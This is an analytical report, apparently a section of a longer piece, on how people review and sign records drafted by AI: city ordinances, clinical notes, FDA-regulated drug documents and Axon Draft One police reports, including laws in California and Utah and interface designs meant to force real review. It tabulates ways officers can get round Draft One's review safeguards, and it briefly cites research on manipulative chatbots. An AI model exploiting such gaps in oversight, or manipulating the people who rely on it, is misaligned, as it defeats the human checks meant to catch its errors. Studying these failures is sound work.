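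The ordinance allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no such zone, as Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) points out. ChatGPT had also drafted an ordinance on water connections with a $25 annual fee, which the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge. Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees and that the council later rescinded the data centre law.

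Spell says a person reviews every ordinance, but he also said the city adopts ChatGPT's text unchanged when it already does what he needs. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) contrasts his account with the logs, in which some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. One anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

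These facts don't prove that Spell's statement is false. Session length measures drafting, and Spell could have read the text afterwards, in another program or on paper. Somebody may also have read the anti-discrimination policy closely and found nothing to change. The missing zone is better evidence about the quality of the review, because anyone who compared the ordinance with the city's code should have noticed the omission. The fee is similar evidence, because the city employed someone who could recognise the mistake, but the review did not get it corrected before the vote.

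Nobody told the council that AI had written the text, so its members may have assumed a lawyer or specialist had already checked it. The lawyers in *Lacey* made the same assumption about their citations. Kingsland may not be typical, since the reporter sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments and Spell was unusual in handing over everything.

### Fluent text

Bara argues that AI-written work receives less scrutiny than it needs because it looks polished. He offers no measurements, but the errors that Fox and colleagues found suggest how this could happen. In one consultation, the patient said the pain had started "yesterday", and the note gave a specific calendar date. In another, the doctor suggested a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Neither error is obvious from reading the note, and the precise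 date even makes it seem more careful.

Omissions from a note are even harder to spot, because there is no sentence to check. They are also harder for software to detect. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, AI models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with a missing fact. An organisation that adds a second AI model to check the first would therefore catch many invented statements but relatively few omissions.

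### Trust from earlier drafts

A reviewer who has seen fifty good drafts in a row will read the next one faster. Fox and colleagues report that participants at a workshop held by the UK medicines regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. This is partly reasonable, since reviewers don't have time to check everything equally closely.

But fifty good drafts are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If 2% of drafts contained a serious error, a reviewer would still have a 36% chance of seeing none in fifty drafts. Even at 6%, the chance would be about one in twenty. Reviewers also count a draft as good if they notice nothing wrong with it, so the errors they miss increase their trust.

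Bara adds that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to check it. An experienced employee may catch the software's errors at first but miss more of them after months without practice. The Davis trial lasted only two months and the shopping-assistant study only minutes, so neither could detect such a decline. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes go unedited over time as an early sign that doctors are becoming less careful, though this number would also rise if the scribe improved.

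### Access to the facts

A doctor who reviews a scribe's note has the large advantage of having been in the room. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examines notes from 30,000 consultations and estimates that in more than 45% of them, clinicians made at least one edit that had no basis in the material given to the software. The estimate comes from an AI tool's labels, adjusted after people checked a sample. Some of those edits may be mistakes, but many presumably record what the doctor had seen or knew about the patient.

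The advantage fades with time. The Davis doctors typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, while they could still remember it. A doctor who signs a week's notes on Friday afternoon has to rely on the draft alone for many of them.

Other signatories never had the facts. Stephan had not dealt with the borrowers, and Spell was not the person who knew how the water fees worked. Pellworth's president could not learn about the old file server by rereading her firm's security plan, because the plan doesn't mention it. Studies of doctors may therefore make review look more effective than it is in most organisations, where the signatory often knows only what is in the record.

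### A time budget for one signatory

Volume is the easiest cause to calculate. A signatory can properly check every record only if the number of records per day times the minutes per check is no more than the minutes available.

| Minutes per honest check | Most records in 2 hours | Most records in an 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 480 |
| 4.5 | 26 | 106 |
| 15 | 8 | 32 |
| 60 | 2 | 8 |

*For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 90 minutes to edit every note. If the clinic allows 30 minutes, the doctor can check six notes properly and sign the other 14 without checking, or spend a minute and a half on each of the 20.

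Faster drafting does not shorten the check, though a good design might, for instance by showing each statement next to its source. If the clinic uses the time the scribe saves to book ten more patients, the doctor needs 135 minutes for review, 45 more than before. A manager who looks only at drafting time will see a gain in productivity but not the extra checking the doctor has to fit in.

Stephan had too many affidavits to check properly. If comparing an affidavit with the loan file takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 a day, so his 476 a day would have needed 15 people. At Cigna, even five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Training and goodwill could not have made proper checks possible, and the companies could have worked that out from the number of documents alone.

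Pellworth's president could find the time much more easily. At five minutes for each of the 110 requirements, she would need a little over nine hours, once a year. Her main difficulty is that she could spend those hours on the plan and its evidence and still not learn about the file server. She would do better to spend part of the time with the IT manager and a few people who work from home, asking them to show her every system they log in to.

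## Rules for signing software-drafted records in medicines and policing

The SPRS entry for Pellworth would look the same whether its president spent nine hours on her review or clicked "Affirm" after ten seconds. Drug makers and some American police officers sign under rules that specify in more detail what a signature must contain or mean. The main American rule for drug makers dates from 1997 and focuses on proving who signed which record. Legislators passed the police laws in 2025 because software had started to draft the reports.

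### Name, time and meaning

A drug maker's staff sign many kinds of record, such as ingredient specifications, tank-cleaning procedures and batch histories. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) sets out the full text of 21 CFR Part 11, which gives the conditions under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. Other regulations determine which records the firm needs.

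Every signed record must show the signatory's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must appear whether a person reads the record on a screen or on paper.

Suppose a language model drafts a cleaning procedure, a production supervisor edits it and the head of quality approves it. The supervisor signs for authorship and the head of quality for approval, so an inspector can see who took which role. But the supervisor may have written hardly any of the text. The four signature meanings in the rule are examples, so the firm could add one for reviewing a machine draft, but it doesn't have to.

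The firm must link each signature to its record, for example by cryptography, so that nobody can cut it out or copy it onto another record "by ordinary means". The firm must verify a person's identity before assigning them a signature, which nobody else may ever use. Unless the system uses biometrics, signing takes at least two components, such as a user name and a password. In a single session, a signatory must enter all of them for the first record but only one for each later record, so a manager approving forty procedures can enter a user name once and a password forty times.

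The firm also needs written policies that hold people accountable for whatever they do under their electronic signatures. The stated purpose is to deter falsification. The firm must also certify to the FDA, over a handwritten signature, that it intends its electronic signatures to be legally binding. These provisions make it hard for an employee to claim later that someone else signed, or that an electronic signature was less binding than a handwritten one. They do little to stop an employee from signing a record under her own name without reading it.

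Part 11 also requires an audit trail, a computer-generated, time-stamped log of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not hide what was recorded before. If the language model works inside the firm's document system, the log should therefore preserve the model's original text. If the supervisor uses a chatbot in another window and pastes in the result, the log shows only that the supervisor entered eight pages at 10:14. An inspector might guess that a chatbot wrote the text, but Part 11 doesn't require anyone to record its source.

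### Unreviewed AI documents at a drug maker

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, according to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April. FDA found that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy or compliance.

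The FDA cited Purolea for the missing review and did not object in principle to its use of AI. PharmTech (2026) explains that the FDA needed no AI-specific rule, because it relied on an existing regulation that makes a firm's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures. The letter also didn't cite Part 11. A valid electronic signature would not have helped Purolea, because the quality unit must review the document as well as sign it.

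The investigators also told Purolea that it should have validated its manufacturing process before distributing any products. The company replied that it hadn't known this because the AI agent, in the letter's wording, "never told you it was required". Purolea's owner might have read every draft carefully and still missed the requirement, because a reviewer needs to know the law well enough to notice what a draft omits.

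If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit will have to review and clear any AI output used for compliance. The FDA's warning letter to Purolea is a weak guide to how the agency would treat a better firm that let one faulty AI-drafted procedure through, because inspectors had also found insects and filth in Purolea's building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), so the agency had written very little on the subject.

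### Europe's draft rules on AI in manufacturing

Annex 11 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice covers drug makers' computer systems, and the current version dates from 2011. The EU has been revising it and the guide's chapter on documentation, and has proposed a new Annex 22 on AI. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered all three drafts and has closed. The revised documentation chapter would clarify the requirements for electronic records and signatures, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*.

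None of this is known to have become binding. Scilife, a software vendor, reported in 2026 that the European Medicines Agency's inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of the year, with no effective date. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described it as a consultation draft in mid-October. Until a revision takes effect, the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies.

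The draft is available as *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. It would bar language models, and any model that may give different answers to identical inputs, from "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Firms could use language models for less critical work, but qualified and trained staff would always be responsible for ensuring the output was suitable.

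A drafted specification could arguably fall on either side of this line. A specification determines which ingredients a firm accepts, so an error in it could reach patients. But a firm could argue that a draft has no direct impact until the quality unit approves it. If that argument fails, Purolea could not have used a language model for its specifications even if it had reviewed every word. If it holds, Purolea could have used one, and patients' safety would have depended on the reviewer. Many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as language models and preferred rules that vary with the risk, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*.

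Annex 22 would expect more of human reviewers than Part 11 does. If a firm tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". To check performance, a firm might mix vials with known defects into a batch and count how many the operator catches after the software has passed them. For some critical processes, the rules could mean reviewing every output.

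These provisions are mainly for models such as those that sort vials into "accept" and "reject". For language models in less critical work, firms "may" consider the annex's principles where they apply. Reviewing an AI-drafted procedure is probably harder than inspecting vials, but the firm would have a weaker duty to find out how well the reviewer does it.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

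Axon, which makes the Taser, sells police forces body cameras and Draft One, software that drafts reports from the recordings. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the type of incident, the level of any charge and a length of up to about 800 words, and can type or dictate extra details. The software turns the transcript and these inputs into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where information is missing, and the officer edits it.

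The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that the product uses the dialogue and ignores the video. A draft will therefore omit a threatening gesture unless someone mentioned it aloud or the officer adds it. EFF also asks what happens when someone says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show they are listening, since a draft could present this as agreement or even a confession. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, warns that the transcript may also contain errors before the language model starts working from it.

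In Heber City, Utah, AI software produced a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. A sergeant there explained in an interview, quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Any reader would catch that mistake, but dialogue picked up from a crime drama would be much harder to spot.

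Such errors can matter long after the report is written. Prosecutors may base a charging decision partly on a report, and officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports for the details, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out. An officer who overlooks a false sentence may later use it to remember what happened.

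### The dispute over keeping drafts

Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One did not store its original drafts. If an officer used a different company's records system, they copied the edited text into it, and closing the Draft One window deleted the draft. In a panel discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report.

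The first argument is candid, but it amounts to a concession that the defence might want to see the drafts. The comparison with a word processor is more persuasive, because an officer's discarded phrasing usually reveals little. EFF replies that Draft One involves two parties, and that the text Axon sends and the text the officer edits could count as separate records. EFF has the better case, because a first draft shows what the officer was given to check, and nobody can reconstruct that draft with certainty from the finished report.

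A saved draft doesn't always show who introduced an error. Suppose a report states that a driver admitted to drinking two beers, and the driver denies it. If the sentence is missing from the first draft, it was added during editing. If the sentence is in the first draft but the admission isn't in the recording, the software may have invented it, or the officer may have supplied it while typing or dictating extra details. Axon's system logs that an officer added details but does not store the details themselves.

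Police departments in Colorado have emphasised the officer's responsibility. A spokeswoman for the Boulder police told Westword that every report is still "100 percent the responsibility of each officer who authors it". Officers should answer for errors in their reports, but holding them responsible doesn't help anyone find out how an error happened or how many other reports contain the same kind.

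Some departments could not list the reports Draft One had helped write. When EFF asked for such a list, police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that the reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each report to include a sentence disclosing the use of AI and could search for the product's name. Lafayette had intentionally switched off the product's transparency defaults, as had Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Policing Insight.

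### The laws in California and Utah

Utah's law came first and has been in force since 7 May 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer in any police report or other law enforcement record created partly with generative AI. The author must also certify having "read and reviewed the report or record for accuracy".

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, when the police in Fresno were already using Draft One, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The law took effect at the start of 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires each police agency to have a policy with these elements:

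- The report names every AI program used and states prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer who prepared the report signs to verify having reviewed it and that its facts "are true and correct".
- The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, it keeps a log of who used the AI and which footage went into the report.

The California Public Defenders Association, whose members represent many of the people in these reports, sponsored the bill. Late amendments narrowed the log and established that a draft is not the officer's statement, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524*. The second change is fair to officers because, without it, a lawyer could confront an officer with an error in the draft that the officer had noticed and corrected.

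A Utah officer certifies that they have read and reviewed the report, while a California officer also vouches for its facts. Like the statement in SPRS, California's declaration has no qualification such as "to the best of my knowledge". An officer who wasn't present can truthfully sign a report that records a witness's description of a punch, but should be wary of signing one that records the punch as fact. Axon's standard acknowledgement is weaker, since the officer affirms only a belief that the report accurately represents "my recollection". California agencies would be wise to replace it, which the product allows.

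California's law has stronger requirements than Utah's but is narrower. It applies to software that drafts a report's narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may well not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot, whereas Utah's would. Neither law sets a penalty for a report that lacks the disclosure, although Utah requires agencies to warn employees that they may face discipline for breaking the agency's policy.

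Techdirt argues that officers can blame the software for errors and can't claim statements they didn't write as their own under oath. California's signature requirement largely resolves the second objection, because an officer who verifies the facts adopts the statements, whoever wrote them. Blaming the software also becomes riskier when the first draft is on file, because it may show that the officer added the false sentence.

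### What has happened since

When California passed its law, EFF noted that unless Axon changed the product, police would have to stop using Draft One or save the drafts themselves. Axon did change it, and according to its guide, a feature to retain original drafts was due in December 2025 in response to new legislation. The guide also describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF could not find in the earlier documentation.

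The retention feature is off by default, so each California agency has to switch it on. Agencies can also choose to delete a draft automatically when they delete the footage behind it. An agency that keeps its reports longer than its footage would break California's law by using this option, and Axon advises such agencies against it. In Axon's records system, if an agency redacts a narrative while partly sealing a case, the software deletes the whole original draft. An administrator could easily miss these details until a defence lawyer requested a draft that no longer existed.

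No known public audit has measured how many California agencies comply. The law has clearly changed the product, but nobody has shown that officers now read their drafts more carefully. In Utah, the Heber City sergeant said his department learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" from the frog incident, although Utah officers were already supposed to be certifying their reviews. He estimates that the software saves him six to eight hours a week.

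Time savings on that scale are central to Axon's case. Axon calculates in its *Draft One Product Card* that if eight officers each save an hour per shift, their agency gains the equivalent of an extra eight-hour shift. That holds only if officers still save the hour after reviewing the drafts properly. Techdirt, which is openly critical of Axon, describes two disappointing trials. One was a study of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire. The other was a seven-month test by Lafayette's police of Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names, addresses and similar fields. One officer wrote that errors had increased the time a form took from 30 seconds to three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

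Lafayette's complaints reflect badly on the product, but they also show that officers were evidently checking what it wrote. A department where everyone reports large savings should find out whether its officers are checking too. Form One also shows the limits of California's law, which probably doesn't apply to it because filling in a name on a form isn't writing a narrative, even though a wrong number plate could send the police to the wrong house.

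Prosecutors have been more cautious than many police departments. Those in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI, though they hoped to rely on such reports in future. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested disclosing AI use in each report before the state required it. A small but growing number of Michigan departments have adopted the software, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

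As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making agencies publish which AI safeguards they required, which they left off and which their officers could bypass. The public could then have seen whether a department had switched off its transparency settings, as Lafayette did. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the Senate passed an amended version 28–0, but the House killed the bill on 6 March by striking its enacting clause.

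### What each set of rules can prove

| Question in a dispute | Part 11 (US medicines) | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Named person with a verified identity | Officer who prepared the report | Author of the report |
| When? | Date and time on the record | No requirement | No requirement |
| What did the signature mean? | Whatever the record states, such as "approval" | Officer reviewed the report and its facts are true | Author read and reviewed it for accuracy |
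| Did AI help? | No requirement to disclose | Yes, with the program's name | Yes |
| What did the AI write? | Only if it worked inside the firm's system | First draft on file | No requirement to keep it |
| What changed before signing? | Every change inside the system | Comparison of first draft and final report | No requirement to keep earlier versions |
| Did the signatory read it? | No evidence required | Signatory's word | Signatory's word |

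Part 11 is most useful when someone denies having signed a record or alters it afterwards. If a procedure gives the wrong drying temperature, the firm can show who entered the number and who approved that exact version. California's law is better for finding out what the software contributed. In the case of the driver and the two beers, a defence lawyer in California could compare the report with the first draft and the recording. A lawyer in Utah would know that the report was drafted with AI and might get the recording, but could not count on seeing the draft.

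The times in these records can sometimes prove that a signatory did not read all of what they signed. If the head of quality approved forty long procedures in twenty minutes, she had an average of 30 seconds for each. Draft One's log shows when an officer requested a draft and when the officer signed it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for a 600-word report, so an officer who signed 90 seconds after the request cannot have read it all at that speed. A longer gap proves much less, because the officer may have been doing something else.

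None of the three sets of rules requires the signatory to compare the record with its source. An officer can review a report for accuracy from memory, without replaying the footage, and a quality manager can approve a specification without looking at the test results it is based on. A short note of what the signatory checked, and against what, would be better evidence than another statement that a review took place. For example, an officer might write that they replayed the two minutes in which the driver talked about drinking. The note could also be false, but a lawyer could ask the officer specific questions about it.

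The rules also differ in who is likely to check the records. The FDA can inspect a drug maker's electronic records and the systems that hold them without waiting for a complaint, and it inspected Purolea while the company's products were still on sale. California's law creates no comparable inspector for police drafts. A defence lawyer is the person most likely to request a draft, but most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, often entered before anyone has compared the draft with the recording.

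## Interface designs that separate drafting, scoring and affirming

California and Utah require police officers to sign their software-drafted reports, and the officers sign on a screen that a company designed. Where a law tells officers to read the draft, the company can design the screen so that they can't sign until they have done something that is hard to do without reading it, such as answering a question about the draft or correcting a mistake.

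Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick, habitual decision and make the person think. Clinicians used them before AI, for example as checklists or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Some of the designs below work this way, while others control who can write what.

| Design | Failure it targets | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before the software's result appears | People drift towards the software's answer | Yes, with mixed results |
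| Evidence beside each claim | One verdict hides weak or missing checks | Partly |
| Conclusion fields that software cannot fill | Software writes the reviewer's opinion | Only a related design |
| An "unknown" state | Blanks count as passes | Only as an option for people to choose |
| Options to dispute or decline | Signing is the only way forward | No known test |
| Planted errors and mandatory blanks | People sign without reading | In use, but no known test of accuracy |
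| Separate accounts | The drafter approves the draft | Only between AI programs |

### Judging before the software's result appears

A wrong suggestion can mislead even an expert who can see the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

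One remedy is to collect the person's answer first. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals. The tool hides the AI's assessment until the reviewer has completed their own, then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, the reviewer sees the AI's reasons, an excerpt from the document and the relevant guideline. A reviewer in a hurry could still type anything into their own assessment to reveal the AI's. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a single academic paper and did not test whether it improved reviews.

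In the best-known experiment on the idea, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by picking out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of each meal and choosing a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

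For meals where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs raised this to 27%, which closed less than half of the gap. Over all the meals, forcing did no better than immediate explanations, so it probably reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

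Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs that most reduced over-reliance on the AI were the ones people liked least. A company that chose its interface by staff preference might well choose the one that let the most errors through.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

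Answering before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall improvement. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The answer-first group's unaided answers were no worse than at the start, but participants had lost confidence in them and changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the AI's errors may not be the only cause of the poor results.

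*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out that most healthcare experiments on automation bias involve separate choices, such as yes or no. They are therefore a better guide to automation bias in a finding of "met" or "unmet" than in a number such as 104.

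In the heart-sound experiment, participants could quietly replace their first answer, and many seem to have trusted the AI's advertised accuracy more than their own hearing. To improve the design, the screen could keep both answers when they differ and prompt for new evidence, such as a second listener's opinion. No known study has tested this version.

The choice of questions on the screen also matters. Pellworth's president can find out which computers her staff use from home, but she can't judge unaided whether the firm's encryption has federal validation, so her first answer to that would be a guess.

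### Evidence beside each claim

A green "compliant" label gives a signatory nothing to check. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a more detailed report for software written by AI agents. The report gives each requirement a status (verified, partially verified, violated or not verified), along with the tests behind it and a note of what those tests did not cover. In one example, a payment service must never charge twice when a customer's request is repeated. The report marks this requirement as violated and shows the sequence of requests that produced two payments.

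The report has no overall score, because Sion and April know of no sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. It ends with a recommendation, and a person decides whether to release the software. CMMC requires a total score, so Pellworth cannot leave it out, but the screen could show it after the findings.

The format is only a proposal. Sion and April tested the checks that would feed such a report and call for a separate study of whether the report improves people's decisions. Research on explanations suggests when it might. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the two relevant minutes of a recording meets that condition, but forty pages of exported settings probably don't.

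Genuine evidence can also cover only part of a finding. If Pellworth's screen linked the finding on remote logins to its source, the president would see a correct setting in the email system and nothing about the old file server. The link would help her only if it also showed which machines the test had covered.

An officer who signs a drafted report also has to be able to open the footage. Draft One sensibly shows the footage and transcript beside the draft. But according to Axon, people in a newly created user role cannot view footage by default, though they can read transcripts and may still use Draft One. Until an administrator changes this, they can check the draft only against the transcript, and the draft may repeat the transcript's errors.

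### Conclusion fields that software cannot fill

Delve's critics allege that auditors received reports with their conclusions already written. A direct safeguard is to give the software no access to the conclusion section of the record. The program can collect and describe evidence, but a person must type the conclusion before anyone can submit the record. Sion and April have a similar rule for AI agents: an agent's own tests never count as sufficient evidence that its program works.

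The wording of the field matters too. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card to accompany scientific papers written with AI. Its example states that all interpretations, claims and references "were verified by the authors". The sentence is so general that a template could supply it for every paper, though it may be true of this one.

Signatories can get around an empty field by asking a chatbot for a conclusion and pasting it in. Blocking the paste command would only make them retype it, and could hinder people who use dictation or other assistive software. It would be better to ask for information the chatbot doesn't have, such as whom the signatory spoke to and what that person showed them. Signatories could still lie, but they would have to invent a fact that somebody could check.

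Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a related design that made people answer questions before they could assess an AI's work, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

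People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered what-if questions accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the comparison doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, is hard to reconcile with this result. It links the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions, and it reverses which tasks were harder. Accidentally swapping right and wrong answers in the data would produce both reversals, but it is only a guess that this happened. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment only weakly supports adding questions to a sign-off screen.

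The idea still suits Pellworth. Its plan states that every remote login requires a second proof of identity, which assumes that all remote logins go through the email system. Anyone at the firm who saw that assumption written down might well remember the file server.

### An "unknown" state

Software needs a way to record that it has no answer. Axon says it instructs Draft One's model to leave a bracketed "INSERT" wherever the report seems to need a detail the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height. Binkyte and colleagues instruct a model to write "NEEDS HUMAN CHECK" beside any claim that the author's notes don't support.

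Both methods depend on the model detecting the gap. When a film playing in the background led the software to write that an officer had turned into a frog, it left no blank because it had generated text to put there. Compliance products can use a safer method for many of their findings, because they record which tests they ran. If no test ran, a fixed rule can mark the requirement "unknown" without using a language model. The screen can then withhold the final score until somebody has investigated.

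People need an "unknown" option too, but they may not use it once the software has offered an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because the researchers' AI model almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

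In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later one, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Those who were automatically shown the AI's answer declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI cut accuracy from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence more than doubled.

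The accuracy figures don't describe AI in general, because the questions were designed to induce errors. But people would probably rarely use an "I don't know" button next to a software-generated "met", so the screen should offer the button before it shows the software's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that order.

An official who could face a fraud case has much more to lose than ten cents, so she may be more willing to admit uncertainty. But the participants lost nothing by declining, whereas Pellworth may lose contracts if its president leaves a requirement unresolved.

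### Options to dispute or decline

A signatory may also have evidence that the software is wrong, as Horizon's sub-postmasters did when they counted their cash. A useful dispute button would let the signatory challenge a single entry and give a reason, and would suspend that entry until someone had investigated. The investigator should not work for the software's supplier, because the Post Office's reliance on Fujitsu showed that a supplier's confidence in its own product is weak evidence that the product is right.

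Some products have parts of this design. *DOCUEVAL* lets reviewers flag faulty reasoning and records their explanations. Draft One lets an officer discard a draft and then shows a survey about the reason, though Axon presents the survey as optional and uses the answers to improve the product.

An accident in the study by Sion and April shows why interfaces should display the reasons for a dispute. One AI agent wrote programs and another tested them. In the most thorough version of the process, the tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Six of those blocks came from a fault in the researchers' own system, which ran many of the tests incorrectly, and the other eight remained after they fixed it. Before the fix, one agent whose program had failed rejected the results and correctly explained the fault, but a screen showing only "blocked" would have hidden its explanation.

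People also learn to ignore a screen that often raises false alarms. If Pellworth's product stopped the president 14 times for every 15 correct records, she would soon look for a way round it.

An organisation can keep a dispute option but make it ineffective by slowing disputes down or treating people who raise them as troublemakers. No known experiment has tested whether signatories use such an option when withholding their signature could lose a contract or annoy a colleague.

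### Draft One's planted errors and mandatory blanks

Draft One has the fullest set of on-screen safeguards described here, and Axon's guide makes their weaknesses fairly easy to find.

| Safeguard | Is it on? | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer can't submit a report that still contains an "INSERT" statement | Always | Delete the statement without adding the detail |
| The software plants absurd sentences, which the officer must remove | If the agency chooses | Skim for the absurd sentence |
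| The officer must change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | If the agency chooses, as a requirement or a recommendation | Move a paragraph |
| The officer types their name under an acknowledgement | Always, but the agency can change the wording | In one version, copy up to half of the draft in pieces before signing |
| The software won't draft reports on felonies or arrests | Unless the agency allows it | Enter a different charge level or deny the arrest, which the log may reveal |

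The planted sentences appear only after the officer has inserted the draft into the report. In one of the guide's examples, a spy network turns out to be a group of "highly trained squirrels". An officer who never looks at the text will be caught, but one who skims it will probably notice the squirrels and may still miss a wrong address. Primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the more realistic errors that researchers planted in their drafts, so a department would be overconfident if it took the removal of absurd sentences as evidence that officers check their drafts carefully.

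Realistic errors, such as a false number plate, would be a better test, but they are dangerous if they stay in the report. The software could reduce the risk by planting a few, then removing them all once the officer had finished and showing the officer which ones they had missed. Drug makers could use defective vials in much the same way to test people who inspect medicines. The police version is only a suggestion, and a department would need to be certain that the software removed every error.

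Mandatory blanks work best when the officer knows the missing fact, but officers can quickly delete them, as EFF notes. Draft One doesn't count these deletions towards the required changes, but that matters only if the agency has set a minimum. A better control would make the officer either supply the fact or select "not known", which would then appear in the report.

The minimum-change rule measures the wrong thing. In a 600-word draft, a 10% threshold requires changing 60 words, which an officer can do by moving a 60-word paragraph. If the draft was accurate, the officer still has to alter it and may introduce a mistake.

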